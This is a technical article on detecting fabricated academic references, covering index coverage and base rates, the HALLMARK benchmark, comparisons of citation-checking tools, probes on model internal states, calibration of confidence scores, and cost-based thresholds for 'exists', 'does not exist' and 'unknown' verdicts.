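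A paper, unlike a package, exists whether or not anyone registers it. Crossref, a non-profit, registers DOIs and stores the details that publishers send, without correcting them. OpenAlex, an open index built largely on Crossref and a discontinued Microsoft index, listed 271.3 million works in November 2025 (Borrego and Urbano, 2025, *OpenAlex*). Users can include another 192 million lower-quality records, which should reduce misses but may add doubtful matches. Borrego and Urbano cite a test in which OpenAlex contained 93% of the publications that other indexes listed for a French engineering school. They also found the economist Claudia Goldin's work split across three author profiles, so comparing authors can go wrong even when the index has the paper.

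### How much a miss tells

An empty search result from a large index is evidence that the item does not exist. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the index misses real works and how common fabrication is. A strict open-world reading, which would conclude nothing from the empty result, is therefore too cautious.

Suppose that 2% of references are fabricated, that an index misses 5% of real works, and that it wrongly returns a match for 1% of fabricated ones. Of 10,000 references, 200 are fabricated, and the search finds nothing for 198 of them. It also finds nothing for 490 of the 9,800 real ones. The probability that an unfound reference is fabricated is therefore 198/688, or about 0.29. A checker that reported "does not exist" whenever the search found nothing would be wrong about seven times in ten.

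A match is much more informative than a failed search. The search finds 9,310 real references and only two fabricated ones, so a reference that is found is real with probability 0.9998. The index could miss only about one real work in 1,000 if "not found" were to mean a 0.95 probability of fabrication at the same base rate. At the base rate of 0.14% that İlter reported for survey papers, a reference not found in the original index would be fabricated with probability 0.03.

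Adding indexes seems to solve the problem. If three indexes each missed 5% of real works, and their misses were independent, only one real work in 8,000 would be missing from all three. A reference missing from all three would then have a 0.99 probability of being fabricated.

The gaps in different bibliographic indexes aren't independent. OpenAlex takes much of its data from Crossref, so a paper that a publisher never registered may be missing from both. Theses, workshop papers and technical reports are hard to find in most indexes, and very recent papers may not be in any of them yet. A misspelt title or a badly extracted reference can also make every query fail, even if the indexes contain the paper.

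Matches in different databases can also come from the same source. Borrego and Urbano describe a study of three journals from one publisher in which at least 9% of the references deposited in Crossref did not appear in the articles. Platforms that use Crossref copied these references.

### Four rules for one set of references

Kim and colleagues measured how much the rule for combining lookups matters. Their benchmark, HALLMARK, contains 2,526 references in BibTeX format, of which 1,036 are real. Nearly all the real ones come from five large machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2023. The researchers got the fabricated ones by altering real references according to fixed rules, having language models invent some, writing others by hand to defeat particular checks, and collecting 108 from documented incidents.

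They sorted the fabrications into 14 types at three levels of difficulty, according to the effort a person would need to expose them. The easy types include a DOI that leads nowhere and a year in the future. Among the medium ones are a real paper with the wrong authors and a working DOI attached to invented details. The hard types include complete but realistic inventions and titles that are off by a word or two, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". Every reference also comes with the correct results of six smaller tests:

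- whether the DOI works
- whether the title exists
- whether the authors match
- whether the venue is right
- whether the fields are complete
- whether the databases agree

These results show which check a tool got wrong, not only that its verdict was wrong.

Kim and colleagues searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for 1,119 references, 606 of them fabricated. They counted an index as confirming a reference if it returned a title at least 85% similar. They applied three rules to the same search results and compared the rules with bibtex-updater, a tool they had built alongside the benchmark. The last column below shows what each pair of rates would give for a list in which 2% of references are fabricated.

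| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision at 2% fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any index misses | 0.835 | 0.729 | 2% |
| Flag if at least two miss | 0.417 | 0.201 | 4% |
| Flag only if all three miss | 0.251 | 0.049 | 9% |
| bibtex-updater | 0.820 | 0.051 | 25% |

A system that flagged a reference whenever any one index returned no match would wrongly flag nearly three in four real references, and its flags would be barely more accurate than random ones. Language models with access to the indexes tend to use this rule without being told to. Kim and colleagues told models to cross-check several databases, but the models often flagged a reference as soon as one search found nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged about 3.4 times as many real references with a lookup tool as without one. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real references without lookups and 48% with them.

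Requiring a title to be absent from all three indexes removes most false alarms, but also most detections. The rule checks only the title, so it accepts a real title with the wrong authors or venue. The bibtex-updater tool checks whether a reference is absent from every source and also whether it contradicts the records the tool finds. This restores the detection rate to 0.820 at almost the same false alarm rate.

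The three indexes also tended to miss the same references. On average, each missed about a third of the real references. If their gaps had been independent, at most 3.5% of real references would have been missing from all three, but 4.9% were. That is about the same as the 5% miss rate of the single hypothetical index in the worked example.

The ranking of the rules is more reliable than the exact rates. Kim and colleagues treat the results for bibtex-updater as an upper bound because they designed the tool and the test together. Its false alarm rate rose to 0.080 on a second set of references. The rule that requires three misses may do better in practice than its benchmark result of 0.251. Of 72 fabrications from documented incidents, 40 were complete inventions, the kind this rule can catch, whereas the benchmark includes roughly equal numbers of each type. But the benchmark includes a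 real reference only if at least two databases contained its title. Ordinary reference lists include theses and reports that would fail this test, so the false alarm rate could well be higher on those lists.

Semantic Scholar dropped out of the comparison because it rejected the researchers' access key on every request, and their software switched without warning to a shared service with strict limits. OpenAlex also began to require a key in early 2026, which disabled the part of the software that accessed OpenAlex without one. Kim and colleagues point out that a checker that treats such a failed lookup as "no record found" makes an accusation based on a service problem.

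### How 17% became 13 references

Such errors can badly distort a result, as they did in İlter's audit of 50 survey papers. In the first version, from January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of citations were "phantoms" that led to no digital object, and took this as evidence of widespread fabrication. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of causes, İlter re-examined the data, withdrew the claim and published a new audit of the same papers in November.

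The original program read references from PDFs. When the PDF text lost the space after a DOI, the program included the next words in the identifier and looked up strings such as "10.1145/3544548.3581340.URLhttps". The lookup failed, and the program recorded the identifier as invented. Of 154 "broken links", 116 had extra text attached and 33 were cut short. The program also treated fragments of tables and captions as references, and extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

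For the new audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files, which produced 9,281 references instead of 5,514 fragments and citations. Each reference received one of seven outcomes, and a failed lookup no longer counted as evidence that the reference did not exist.

| Outcome | Meaning | References |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | An identifier or a title search confirms the work | 8,645 |
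| Partial match | The closest title is between 50% and 85% similar | 277 |
| Grey literature | A web page, software, dataset or similar item | 261 |
| Metadata error | The work exists, but its identifier fails or belongs to another work | 41 |
| Not found | Every lookup finished, and no title reached 50% similarity | 37 |
| Identifier mismatch | The identifier leads to another work, and the cited title is nowhere | 12 |
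| Not checked | A lookup failed, or the entry had too little text | 8 |

İlter set aside grey literature and references that the program could not check, which left 9,012 references. The 326 partial matches, missing titles and identifier mismatches went through a second search that compared authors, then a manual review. The review identified 189 as existing works, some under a later title, and 19 as real works missing from the indexes. Another 79 were grey literature, 18 had damaged entries and four had altered details. Thirteen were fabricated, or 0.14% of the 9,012, and four remained unresolved. If all four were also fabricated, the rate would be 0.19%.

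None of the 939 original phantoms was among the thirteen fabrications. İlter traced 731 of them to actual references, and the new program automatically verified 652 of those. The other 208 phantoms corresponded to no reference. Nine of the thirteen fabrications were in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing.

Even with better data, "not found" was not a good verdict by itself. The two outcomes closest to "does not exist", not found and identifier mismatch, covered 49 references, of which only five were fabricated. A checker that flagged all 49 as fabricated would have been wrong about 44 of them and would have missed the other eight fabrications, which were among the partial matches.

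The new figure also has weaknesses. An AI assistant prepared the verdicts and İlter reviewed them, but no second person checked them independently, and 280 of the 326 relied on the automatic search and background knowledge. The first pass compared titles but not authors, so a reference with an exact real title and an entirely invented list of authors would have counted as verified and never reached the review. The true number of fabrications could be somewhat higher than 13, though nothing suggests that the rate approaches 17%.

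### Why chimeric references pass

Nine of the thirteen fabrications were chimeric references like the REPE entry. İlter uses "chimeric" for a reference that mixes correct fields with a false one, which may be any field. The correct fields make the reference hard to catch. HALLMARK uses the term more narrowly, for real authors with an invented title.

Two of the nine had the right arXiv identifier. One is the altered Self-Refine entry. The other cites a real preprint on CodeMixBench but adds two authors, changes the title and names a conference as its venue. A test of the identifier alone would approve both. A checker that also compares titles would find a close match and may treat the difference as a revision or a typing error. The correct details show that a real paper exists, but not that it is the paper the reference describes.

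Checking DOIs alone misses many fabrications. In HALLMARK, it caught 57% of the easy ones but only 12% of the medium ones and 9% of the hard ones. Morley gives an example of a citation whose DOI works but leads to a completely different article, while the cited article appears not to exist.

A broken or misdirected identifier is weak evidence against a paper, too. Morley also found a real dental study with a DOI that doesn't work, which can result from a typing error or a change of publisher. Of İlter's 41 metadata errors, 30 involved real works whose identifier belonged to something else. Another two involved numbers that the publisher ACM displays as DOIs but has never registered, so they don't work. A contradiction of this kind shows that the reference is wrong as written, but somebody still has to search for the title before concluding that the work doesn't exist.

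Comparing authors helps only if the search finds the real paper first. For five of İlter's nine chimeric references, the title had changed so much that the search did not find the original. Two more looked like harmless title variants. The comparison flagged the remaining two, but as part of a group of 67 references, only four of which were fabricated. İlter found most of the chimeric references by reading the entries. Only a reader would notice some of the clues, such as the same invented co-authors on two unrelated papers, or an author called "The AI Guy".

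A citation that names the wrong authors may still refer to a real work. One survey credited a 2023 *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A." The name resembles that of the feature's illustrator, Paweł Jońca, so a program probably copied it from the wrong credit line. İlter counted this as a real work with altered details.

A checker also has to compare all the fields with the same record. Morley describes a reference that has the real title and DOI of a paper about fat cells in the journal *Diabetes* but lists Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur as the first authors. These three did publish together, in *Cell* in 2007, so a program that tested the DOI, the title and the authors separately would find support for each. It could detect the mistake only by comparing the names with the author list in the record for that DOI. CiteTracer avoids this error by accepting a reference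 automatically only when one record matches every field.

### Five tools on 104 references

Public tools make these choices differently, so their results vary. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 real and 33 problematic.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
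|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% |

HalRef flagged real references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags were no better than chance in this test. For the other four, about half the flags were correct. Almost a third of the references in the collection were problematic. If only 2% were, and the rates of flagging real and problematic references stayed the same, fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct for any of the five.

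HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, even though it searches only three indexes and reports every reference it can't match. This is probably because it compares only titles, so a missing co-author or an abbreviated venue doesn't trigger a false alarm. But it also accepts a real title with false details, which may explain many of its 15 misses. RefChecker compares many more fields and has a language model search the web for suspicious references. It missed one problematic reference and flagged half the real ones.

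Badalova and Mayr blame many of the errors on faulty extraction from PDFs, incomplete indexes and limited access to those indexes. Faulty extraction also inflated the figure in İlter's first audit.

The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. "Problematic" also covers wrong DOIs, mismatched venues and confusion between a preprint and its published version, so a tool built only to detect nonexistent works will seem to miss references it was right to accept. The false alarm rates are easier to interpret, since any tool should accept the 71 real references. But some tools give warnings or partial matches instead of a plain verdict, and someone has to decide which of these count as flags.

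Developers of such tools report much better results, partly because they use different tests. Li and colleagues report that CiteTracer detected 97.1% of 957 references that conference organisers had rejected as fabricated. That set contains no real references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. On a synthetic set that includes real references, CiteTracer put 97.55% of BibTeX entries in the correct one of its three classes. Those entries came from computer science papers, which its sources cover well, and BibTeX avoids the problems of reading a PDF. CiteTracer did nearly as well on biomedical references, but Badalova and Mayr didn't include it in their comparison.

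### "Refuted" after an empty search

Some fact-checkers use labels that count a lack of supporting evidence as refutation. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines REFUTE to cover both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which a thorough search has found no support. FEVER would label the second kind NotEnoughInfo. The paper's third label, UNCERTAIN, is for claims where the evidence is relevant but doesn't settle the matter.

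They defend the definition by comparing it with a statistical test, in which a hypothesis is accepted only if the evidence is strong enough. REFUTE then means that the evidence doesn't justify accepting the claim, not that the claim is false. This policy is reasonable for a scientific database whose curators want to admit only established findings, but it doesn't suit references, because an editor who sees "refuted" beside a paper will think the paper does not exist.

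The definition also depends heavily on the word "thorough". Ai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 claims about interactions between proteins. Its verdicts matched the curators' labels on 60.3% of 406 claims when it was given one abstract chosen by experts, but agreement fell to 52.2% with five abstracts from a simple search. In both settings, the model answered REFUTE too often because it found no explicit support in the limited text it was given.

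Another part of their test consists of 85 claims that an atomic nucleus has an isomer, a long-lived excited state, with a particular half-life. Physicists have established that 77 of these states exist. They also reported the other eight, but later showed that those do not exist. After a single search that returned five abstracts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the label on 13% of the claims, answered UNCERTAIN on 32%, and was wrong on about 55%. Since REFUTE was the correct verdict for only eight claims, most of its wrong verdicts must have denied states that do exist. ProClaim, the researchers' own system, uses the same model but searches repeatedly and keeps a record of what it finds. It agreed with the label on 52% of the claims, answered UNCERTAIN on 36%, and was wrong on about 12%.

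## Estimating the probability that an item exists

When a lookup can't settle whether a reference exists, a checker can still use what a language model learned in training to estimate how likely the reference is to be real. There are four common ways to get a score from a model, and calibration then turns that score into a probability.

| Step | What it needs | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for its confidence | Any chat model | One query |
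| Read token probabilities | A model that exposes them | One query with a one-word answer |
| Sample repeatedly and measure agreement | Any chat model | Several queries, plus comparing the answers |
| Train a probe on internal states | The model's weights and thousands of labelled examples | Almost nothing after training |
| Fit a calibrator | Scores for labelled examples that resemble the items to check | Almost nothing after fitting |

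### Asking once

The simplest method is to ask a model for a verdict and a number from 0 to 1. The model generates this number the same way as the rest of its reply, and ordinary training does little to make the number match how often the model is right.

The second method uses the probabilities a language model computes as it replies. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An engineer can ask "Is this reference real? Answer Yes or No" and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, the score is 0.75. The score shows whether "Yes" was slightly or much more probable than "No", but some companies do not provide the probabilities.

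Since September 2026, companies have also offered "decision models", which return a probability for each option in a question and write no text. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) paid 1.2 to 5.8 cents per 1,000 legal questions for four decision models, and 6.5 to 66 cents for six chat models.

### Asking several times

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested ways of questioning models about titles they had listed on computer science topics. The approach resembles detectives interviewing witnesses separately with open questions, because people who invent a story rarely invent the same details. The direct version asked the same model ten times whether a title existed and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. The indirect version asked the model in three separate sessions who wrote it, then had the model estimate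 how far the lists of authors overlapped. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model named Mark Braverman and three others in one session and Ran Gelles and two others in another, so the overlap was zero.

They tested 1,000 titles from each model and used a web search to label them real or invented. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles. The researchers evaluated each score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For GPT-4, the best direct question reached 0.887 and the indirect method 0.878. The indirect method did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither method worked well for the smaller Llama models.

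GPT-4 also invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. In all three sessions it gave the authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Consistent answers therefore show only that a title resembles something in the training data, as chimeric references do. The method can also fail on a real paper if the model has learned the title but not the authors.

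Running every version of the test on GPT-4 cost about $74, or 7 cents per title, which Agrawal and colleagues called impractically expensive. Prices have fallen a lot since then. Agrawal and colleagues did not assume that the scores were calibrated. In the direct version, they counted an empty or unusable answer as a "no", even though a failed query is not evidence against the title.

The more recent *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compares 69,557 citations generated by ten models. Keeping only the citations that at least three models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%, and keeping only those that a single model repeated across runs raised it from 28.6% to 88.9%. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a paper exists, but a lack of agreement is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because only one model may cite a real but obscure paper.

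### Reading a model's internal states

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 1. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on labelled examples. The trained probe can score a name or a citation while the model is still generating text, with almost no extra computation.

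*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) describes probes trained to detect invented names, dates, citations and other entities. The researchers asked models for long, detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and published research. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated, so the training data did not distinguish "unknown" from "does not exist".

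The labels also contain errors. In a test with 904 false details planted in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process detected 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, had an AUC of 0.71. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the better probe detected 72% of hallucinated ones. At those rates, if 2% of entities were hallucinated, about one flag in eight would be correct. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use.

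The probes worked almost as well on text written by a different model, with an AUC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the original. They therefore can't depend mainly on an internal sign that a model is making things up, since the probed model had not written the text. They more likely detect a mismatch between the text and what the probed model learned in training. Probes on larger models also performed better, which fits this explanation.

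Later studies have looked at citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) first trained a probe on 4,026 general statements, half of them true. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.947, but on 4,587 citations from the same model its AUC was 0.434, no better than chance. A new probe trained on about half of those citations reached 0.886 on the rest, which were given in answer to different questions. Naboulsi also checked whether the new probe was only detecting hard questions, and found that a measure of difficulty barely separated real citations from fabricated ones.

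The internal states of Tülu-3-8B therefore carry information about whether a citation is fabricated, but a general truth probe did not find it. Naboulsi warns that this does not show that the model "knows" a citation is fake. The result comes from only this one fairly small model, run in a compressed form. A language model labelled the citations, and in a sample Naboulsi checked by hand, 78% of the "fabricated" labels were right.

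Other researchers have split the task into parts. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* trains a separate probe for each field of a reference, since models get some fields, such as the author list, wrong more often than others. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where an entity begins and ends, and another to detect whether it is hallucinated.

A probe doesn't always outperform a simpler method. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested probes on four small models' answers to medical exam questions. The probes beat two measures of uncertainty in the models' output by 6 to 11 points of AUC, but only matched the method of comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

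### From a score to a probability

A calibrator is a rule that replaces each raw score with an estimate of how often items with that score are real. An engineer fits it to the scores of items already known to be real or not real. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve to these examples. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which can follow the data more closely but needs more examples. Temperature scaling uses a single number to make all the scores more or less extreme.

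The expected calibration error is the weighted average gap between scores and observed frequencies, so it measures how much correction the scores need. Researchers usually compute it over ten score bands of equal width. This invented example has 200 references, which fall into only three of the bands.

| Average score | References | Real | Share real | Gap | Gap × share of references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
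| 0.95 | 120 | 102 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.0600 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| 0.35 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| All | 200 | 147 | 0.735 | | 0.12 |

The expected calibration error is 0.12. A calibrator could replace 0.95 with 0.85, 0.75 with 0.60 and 0.35 with 0.50, which would reduce the error on these references to zero. If every reference in a band has the same score, the AUC is 0.69 before and after calibration, because the calibrator does not change the order of the references. A checker that gave all 200 references a score of 0.735 would also have no calibration error, but its AUC would be 0.5, so it would be useless for deciding which references to examine first.

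These differences also appear in practice. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split answers into separate claims and scored each one. On trivia questions, this method had a calibration error of only 0.006 for GPT-4o, but an AUC of 0.62. A simple baseline had a higher calibration error, 0.090, but a better AUC, 0.77. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 judged possible answers to medical questions and reported its confidence. Its calibration error was fairly good, at 0.085, but its AUC was only 0.69, the same as in the invented example.

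A score can rank answers well and still be a poor estimate of probability. *HalluScan* (2026) tested self-consistency, which scores an answer by how well repeated samples agree. Self-consistency was the second best of six methods at ranking answers, but it had a calibration error of 0.372. Most answers received a hallucination score between 0.05 and 0.20, yet between 39% and 69% of the answers in that range were hallucinated. Someone who read the scores as probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk.

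Similarly, the medical probes that Mishra and colleagues tested ranked answers better than two measures of uncertainty did, but their raw scores were severely miscalibrated. A calibrator can correct such scores but can't fix a poor ranking.

### Judging references from memory

Kim and colleagues compared the confidence of twelve models with their accuracy. The models had no lookup tools, so they had to judge the references in HALLMARK from memory.

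| Model | Calibration error | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.041 | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.052 | 91% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.190 | 84% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.297 | 48% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.316 | 91% | 70% |

Eight of the twelve models had a calibration error above 0.2, a level Kim and colleagues consider unreliable. A model could raise few false alarms and still be poorly calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had the lowest false alarm rate but the second-highest calibration error, and it missed more than half of the fabrications.

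Most of the real papers in that test appeared between 2021 and 2023, so the models could have seen them in training. The researchers ran a second test with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 fabricated references. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers in the first test and 75.9% in the second. Eight models, including GPT-5.1, had false alarm rates between 59.5% and 88.7% in the second test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 got only moderately worse. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.3% of the newer papers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.0%, almost the same as on the older papers when the researchers ran both tests in May 2026.

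Most of the models did badly because, without an index, a model can judge a title only by how well it fits what it learned in training. Its training data contains neither papers published later nor papers that don't exist. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the real papers published before its training ended and 2% of fabricated ones. A fabricated paper dated to that period is nearly five times as likely to be unfamiliar as a real one (98% against 20%). If 2% of references are fabricated, the probability that an unfamiliar one from that period is fabricated is about 9%. But the model recognises almost no real papers published after its training, so for an unfamiliar title from after training, the probability stays near 2%. Flagging both titles treats the model's memory as a complete index, which is the closed-world assumption again. The same problem affects old papers that few people have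 cited.

The two Claude models may have resisted this error because they account better for what they don't know. But their training also ended later than most of the other models', so they may have seen some of the papers. Kim and colleagues couldn't fully separate these explanations. They tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could name a paper's authors from its title alone, and the results suggested good calibration rather than memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another model with recent training data, performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kim and colleagues treat all this as preliminary.

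Reminding models of their training cutoff date reduced false alarms, mostly because the models answered "uncertain" more often. That is the right answer for an unfamiliar recent paper, since the model has learned nothing about it. Newer models will recognise newer papers, but each will have the same problem with papers that appear after its own training.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

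A checker may show a model the closest records in an index and ask which one a reference describes. If the reference is fabricated, the right answer is "none of these". Demir tested a similar choice in law. American courts often follow a citation with a short statement of what the cited case decided, called its holding. In the CaseHOLD dataset, a model reads a passage with the holding removed and chooses the correct one from five. Demir added "none of these" as a sixth option and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 test items, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

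In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna gave an answer and its confidence for each item. When no holding was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. If about 31% of the pilot items had no correct holding, as in the full test, that makes roughly 190 wrong answers. A calibrated model would be wrong on about 9% of answers given at 0.91 confidence, so 190 errors should come with about 1,900 correct answers, which is more than the number of items in the pilot. The model's calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items.

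In the full test, where Demir did not ask for confidence, GPT-6 Luna chose a wrong holding in 67.1% of the items that had no correct one. The six chat models' rates ranged from 37.8% to 85.6%. Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, had the lowest rate, 30.1%, but it also answered "none" on 26.2% of the items that had a correct holding.

GPT-6 Luna's confidence was still somewhat informative. Rejecting answers below 0.90 reduced its wrong choices to about the level Demir achieved with a decision model as a second check. But identifying 0.90 as a suitable cut-off required labelled examples.

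Demir also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 labelled items, which took 90 minutes on one graphics card. The model's calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.023, so its probabilities were accurate on average, but it still chose a wrong holding in 38.1% of the items that had no correct one. The test items came from the same dataset as the training items, so this result doesn't show that the calibration would hold for other legal questions.

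### Better calibration for fact-checking

Several recent methods combine signals. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, first measure the difference between the total probabilities of tokens meaning "true" and tokens meaning "false". They then prompt the model to explain the claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and use a second model to measure how much the explanations contradict each other. If the model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, both explanations should mention it. The final score combines the two measures and is high only when the probability difference is large and the explanations are consistent.

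The method beat stated confidence on all three fact-checking datasets. It reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error from 0.235 to 0.129 on scientific claims, and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.394 to 0.208 on claims that require several steps of reasoning. The remaining errors are still large, and 0.208 counts as unreliable by the standard that Kim and colleagues use.

The method may also overstate certainty, because it sets the certainty score to 1 whenever the two most probable tokens give the same verdict, regardless of their probabilities. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.30, "true" 0.25, "False" 0.24 and "false" 0.21. The combined probabilities are 0.55 for true and 0.45 for false, but the certainty score is still 1.

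Abbasli and colleagues' method had a calibration error of 0.006 for GPT-4o on trivia, but 0.412 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o gave fluent, confident answers that were wrong, and the method's estimates reflected that confidence. Part of the difference may come from the settings, because the trivia result used only agreement between samples and the TruthfulQA result used only the model's rating of its own claims. When a second model questioned the first about its answer, the error on TruthfulQA was 0.112. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that confidence alone isn't enough for such questions and that a checker also needs to question the model further or search for evidence.

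### When the mix of claims changes

A calibrator learns how often items with a given score were real in one collection. In a collection with a different base rate, the same score corresponds to a different probability, even if the model behaves the same way. In the main HALLMARK test, 606 of 1,119 references were fabricated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated checker gives a reference in that test a 0.90 probability of being fabricated. In a conference's reference lists, where perhaps 2% of references are fabricated, the same evidence implies a probability of only about 0.13.

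This error is easy to correct if one knows both base rates. A probability of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing these odds by the odds of fabrication in the old collection (606 to 513) and multiplying by those in the new one (1 to 49) gives about 0.16 to 1, or a probability of 0.13. The correction assumes that real references receive the same range of scores in both collections, and that fabricated ones do too.

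That assumption fails when the items are different. For example, real papers newer than a model's training data start to receive the scores that fabricated references used to get. Changes of subject and source have similar effects. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on one set of medical exam questions and tested them on others. Rewriting the questions in another style lowered the AUC by about 0.10, switching to unfamiliar medical specialties lowered it by 0.03, and moving to two other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. In these cases the scores rank items less accurately, and adjusting the base rate can't fix that.

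Methods designed for calibration can also be unreliable on questions unlike those used to train or calibrate them. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to give better confidence scores before and after they reason. This also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but calibration outside the training material "remains challenging". *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee that does not apply when new questions differ from those used for calibration. In one test on different mathematics questions, a version of the method based on token probabilities did worse than the uncalibrated probabilities.

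The same model can give the same references different scores. Kim and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though it hardly changed the models' ranking. Companies also change the service behind a model's name. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the real papers in the main test, and in September it flagged 15.4%. Anyone who had fitted a calibrator to its May scores would have needed a new set of labelled references to check whether the calibrator still worked.

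## Setting thresholds and combining lookups with probabilities

Whether an editor should print a reference, remove it or look further depends on both the probability that the paper exists and how much harm each mistake would do. With a calibrated probability and rough figures for those harms, the editor can use a short calculation to choose one of the three existence verdicts.

### The cost of each answer

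Let *p* be the probability that an item exists. Suppose that accepting a fabricated item costs *a*, rejecting a real one costs *b*, and answering "unknown" costs *u*, which is mostly the time that somebody then spends looking. Correct answers of "exists" and "does not exist" cost nothing. The average cost of each answer is then:

- "exists": (1 − *p*) × *a*
- "does not exist": *p* × *b*
- "unknown": *u*

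The best answer is the one with the lowest expected loss. "Exists" has a lower expected loss than "unknown" when (1 − *p*) × *a* is below *u*, which means that *p* is above 1 − *u*/*a*. "Does not exist" has a lower expected loss than "unknown" when *p* is below *u*/*b*. Between these two thresholds, "unknown" has the lowest expected loss.

Suppose an editor assigns a loss of 1 to a manual search, 10 to printing a fabricated reference, and 20 to wrongly accusing an author. The verdict should then be "exists" above a probability of 1 − 1/10 = 0.90, "does not exist" below 1/20 = 0.05, and "unknown" in between. For a reference with a probability of 0.70, the expected loss is 3 for "exists", 14 for "does not exist", and 1 for "unknown", so someone should search for it manually.

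This is a version of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a loss of 1 to every error and a loss of *c* to abstaining, so the system answers "yes" when the probability is above 1 − *c*, answers "no" when it is below *c*, and abstains in between. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the version in which different errors have different losses.

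Other users need different thresholds. A lawyer about to file a brief may face sanctions for citing an invented case but can often find a substitute for a real one left out, so *a* might be 200 and *b* only 5. For a casual reader, neither mistake matters much, and searching may be as much trouble as missing a real paper.

| | *a* | *b* | *u* | "Does not exist" below | "Exists" above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
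| Editor | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Lawyer | 200 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.995 |
| Casual reader | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At a probability of 0.93, the editor and the casual reader should accept a reference, while the lawyer should look it up. At 0.15, the lawyer should drop it and the editor should look it up.

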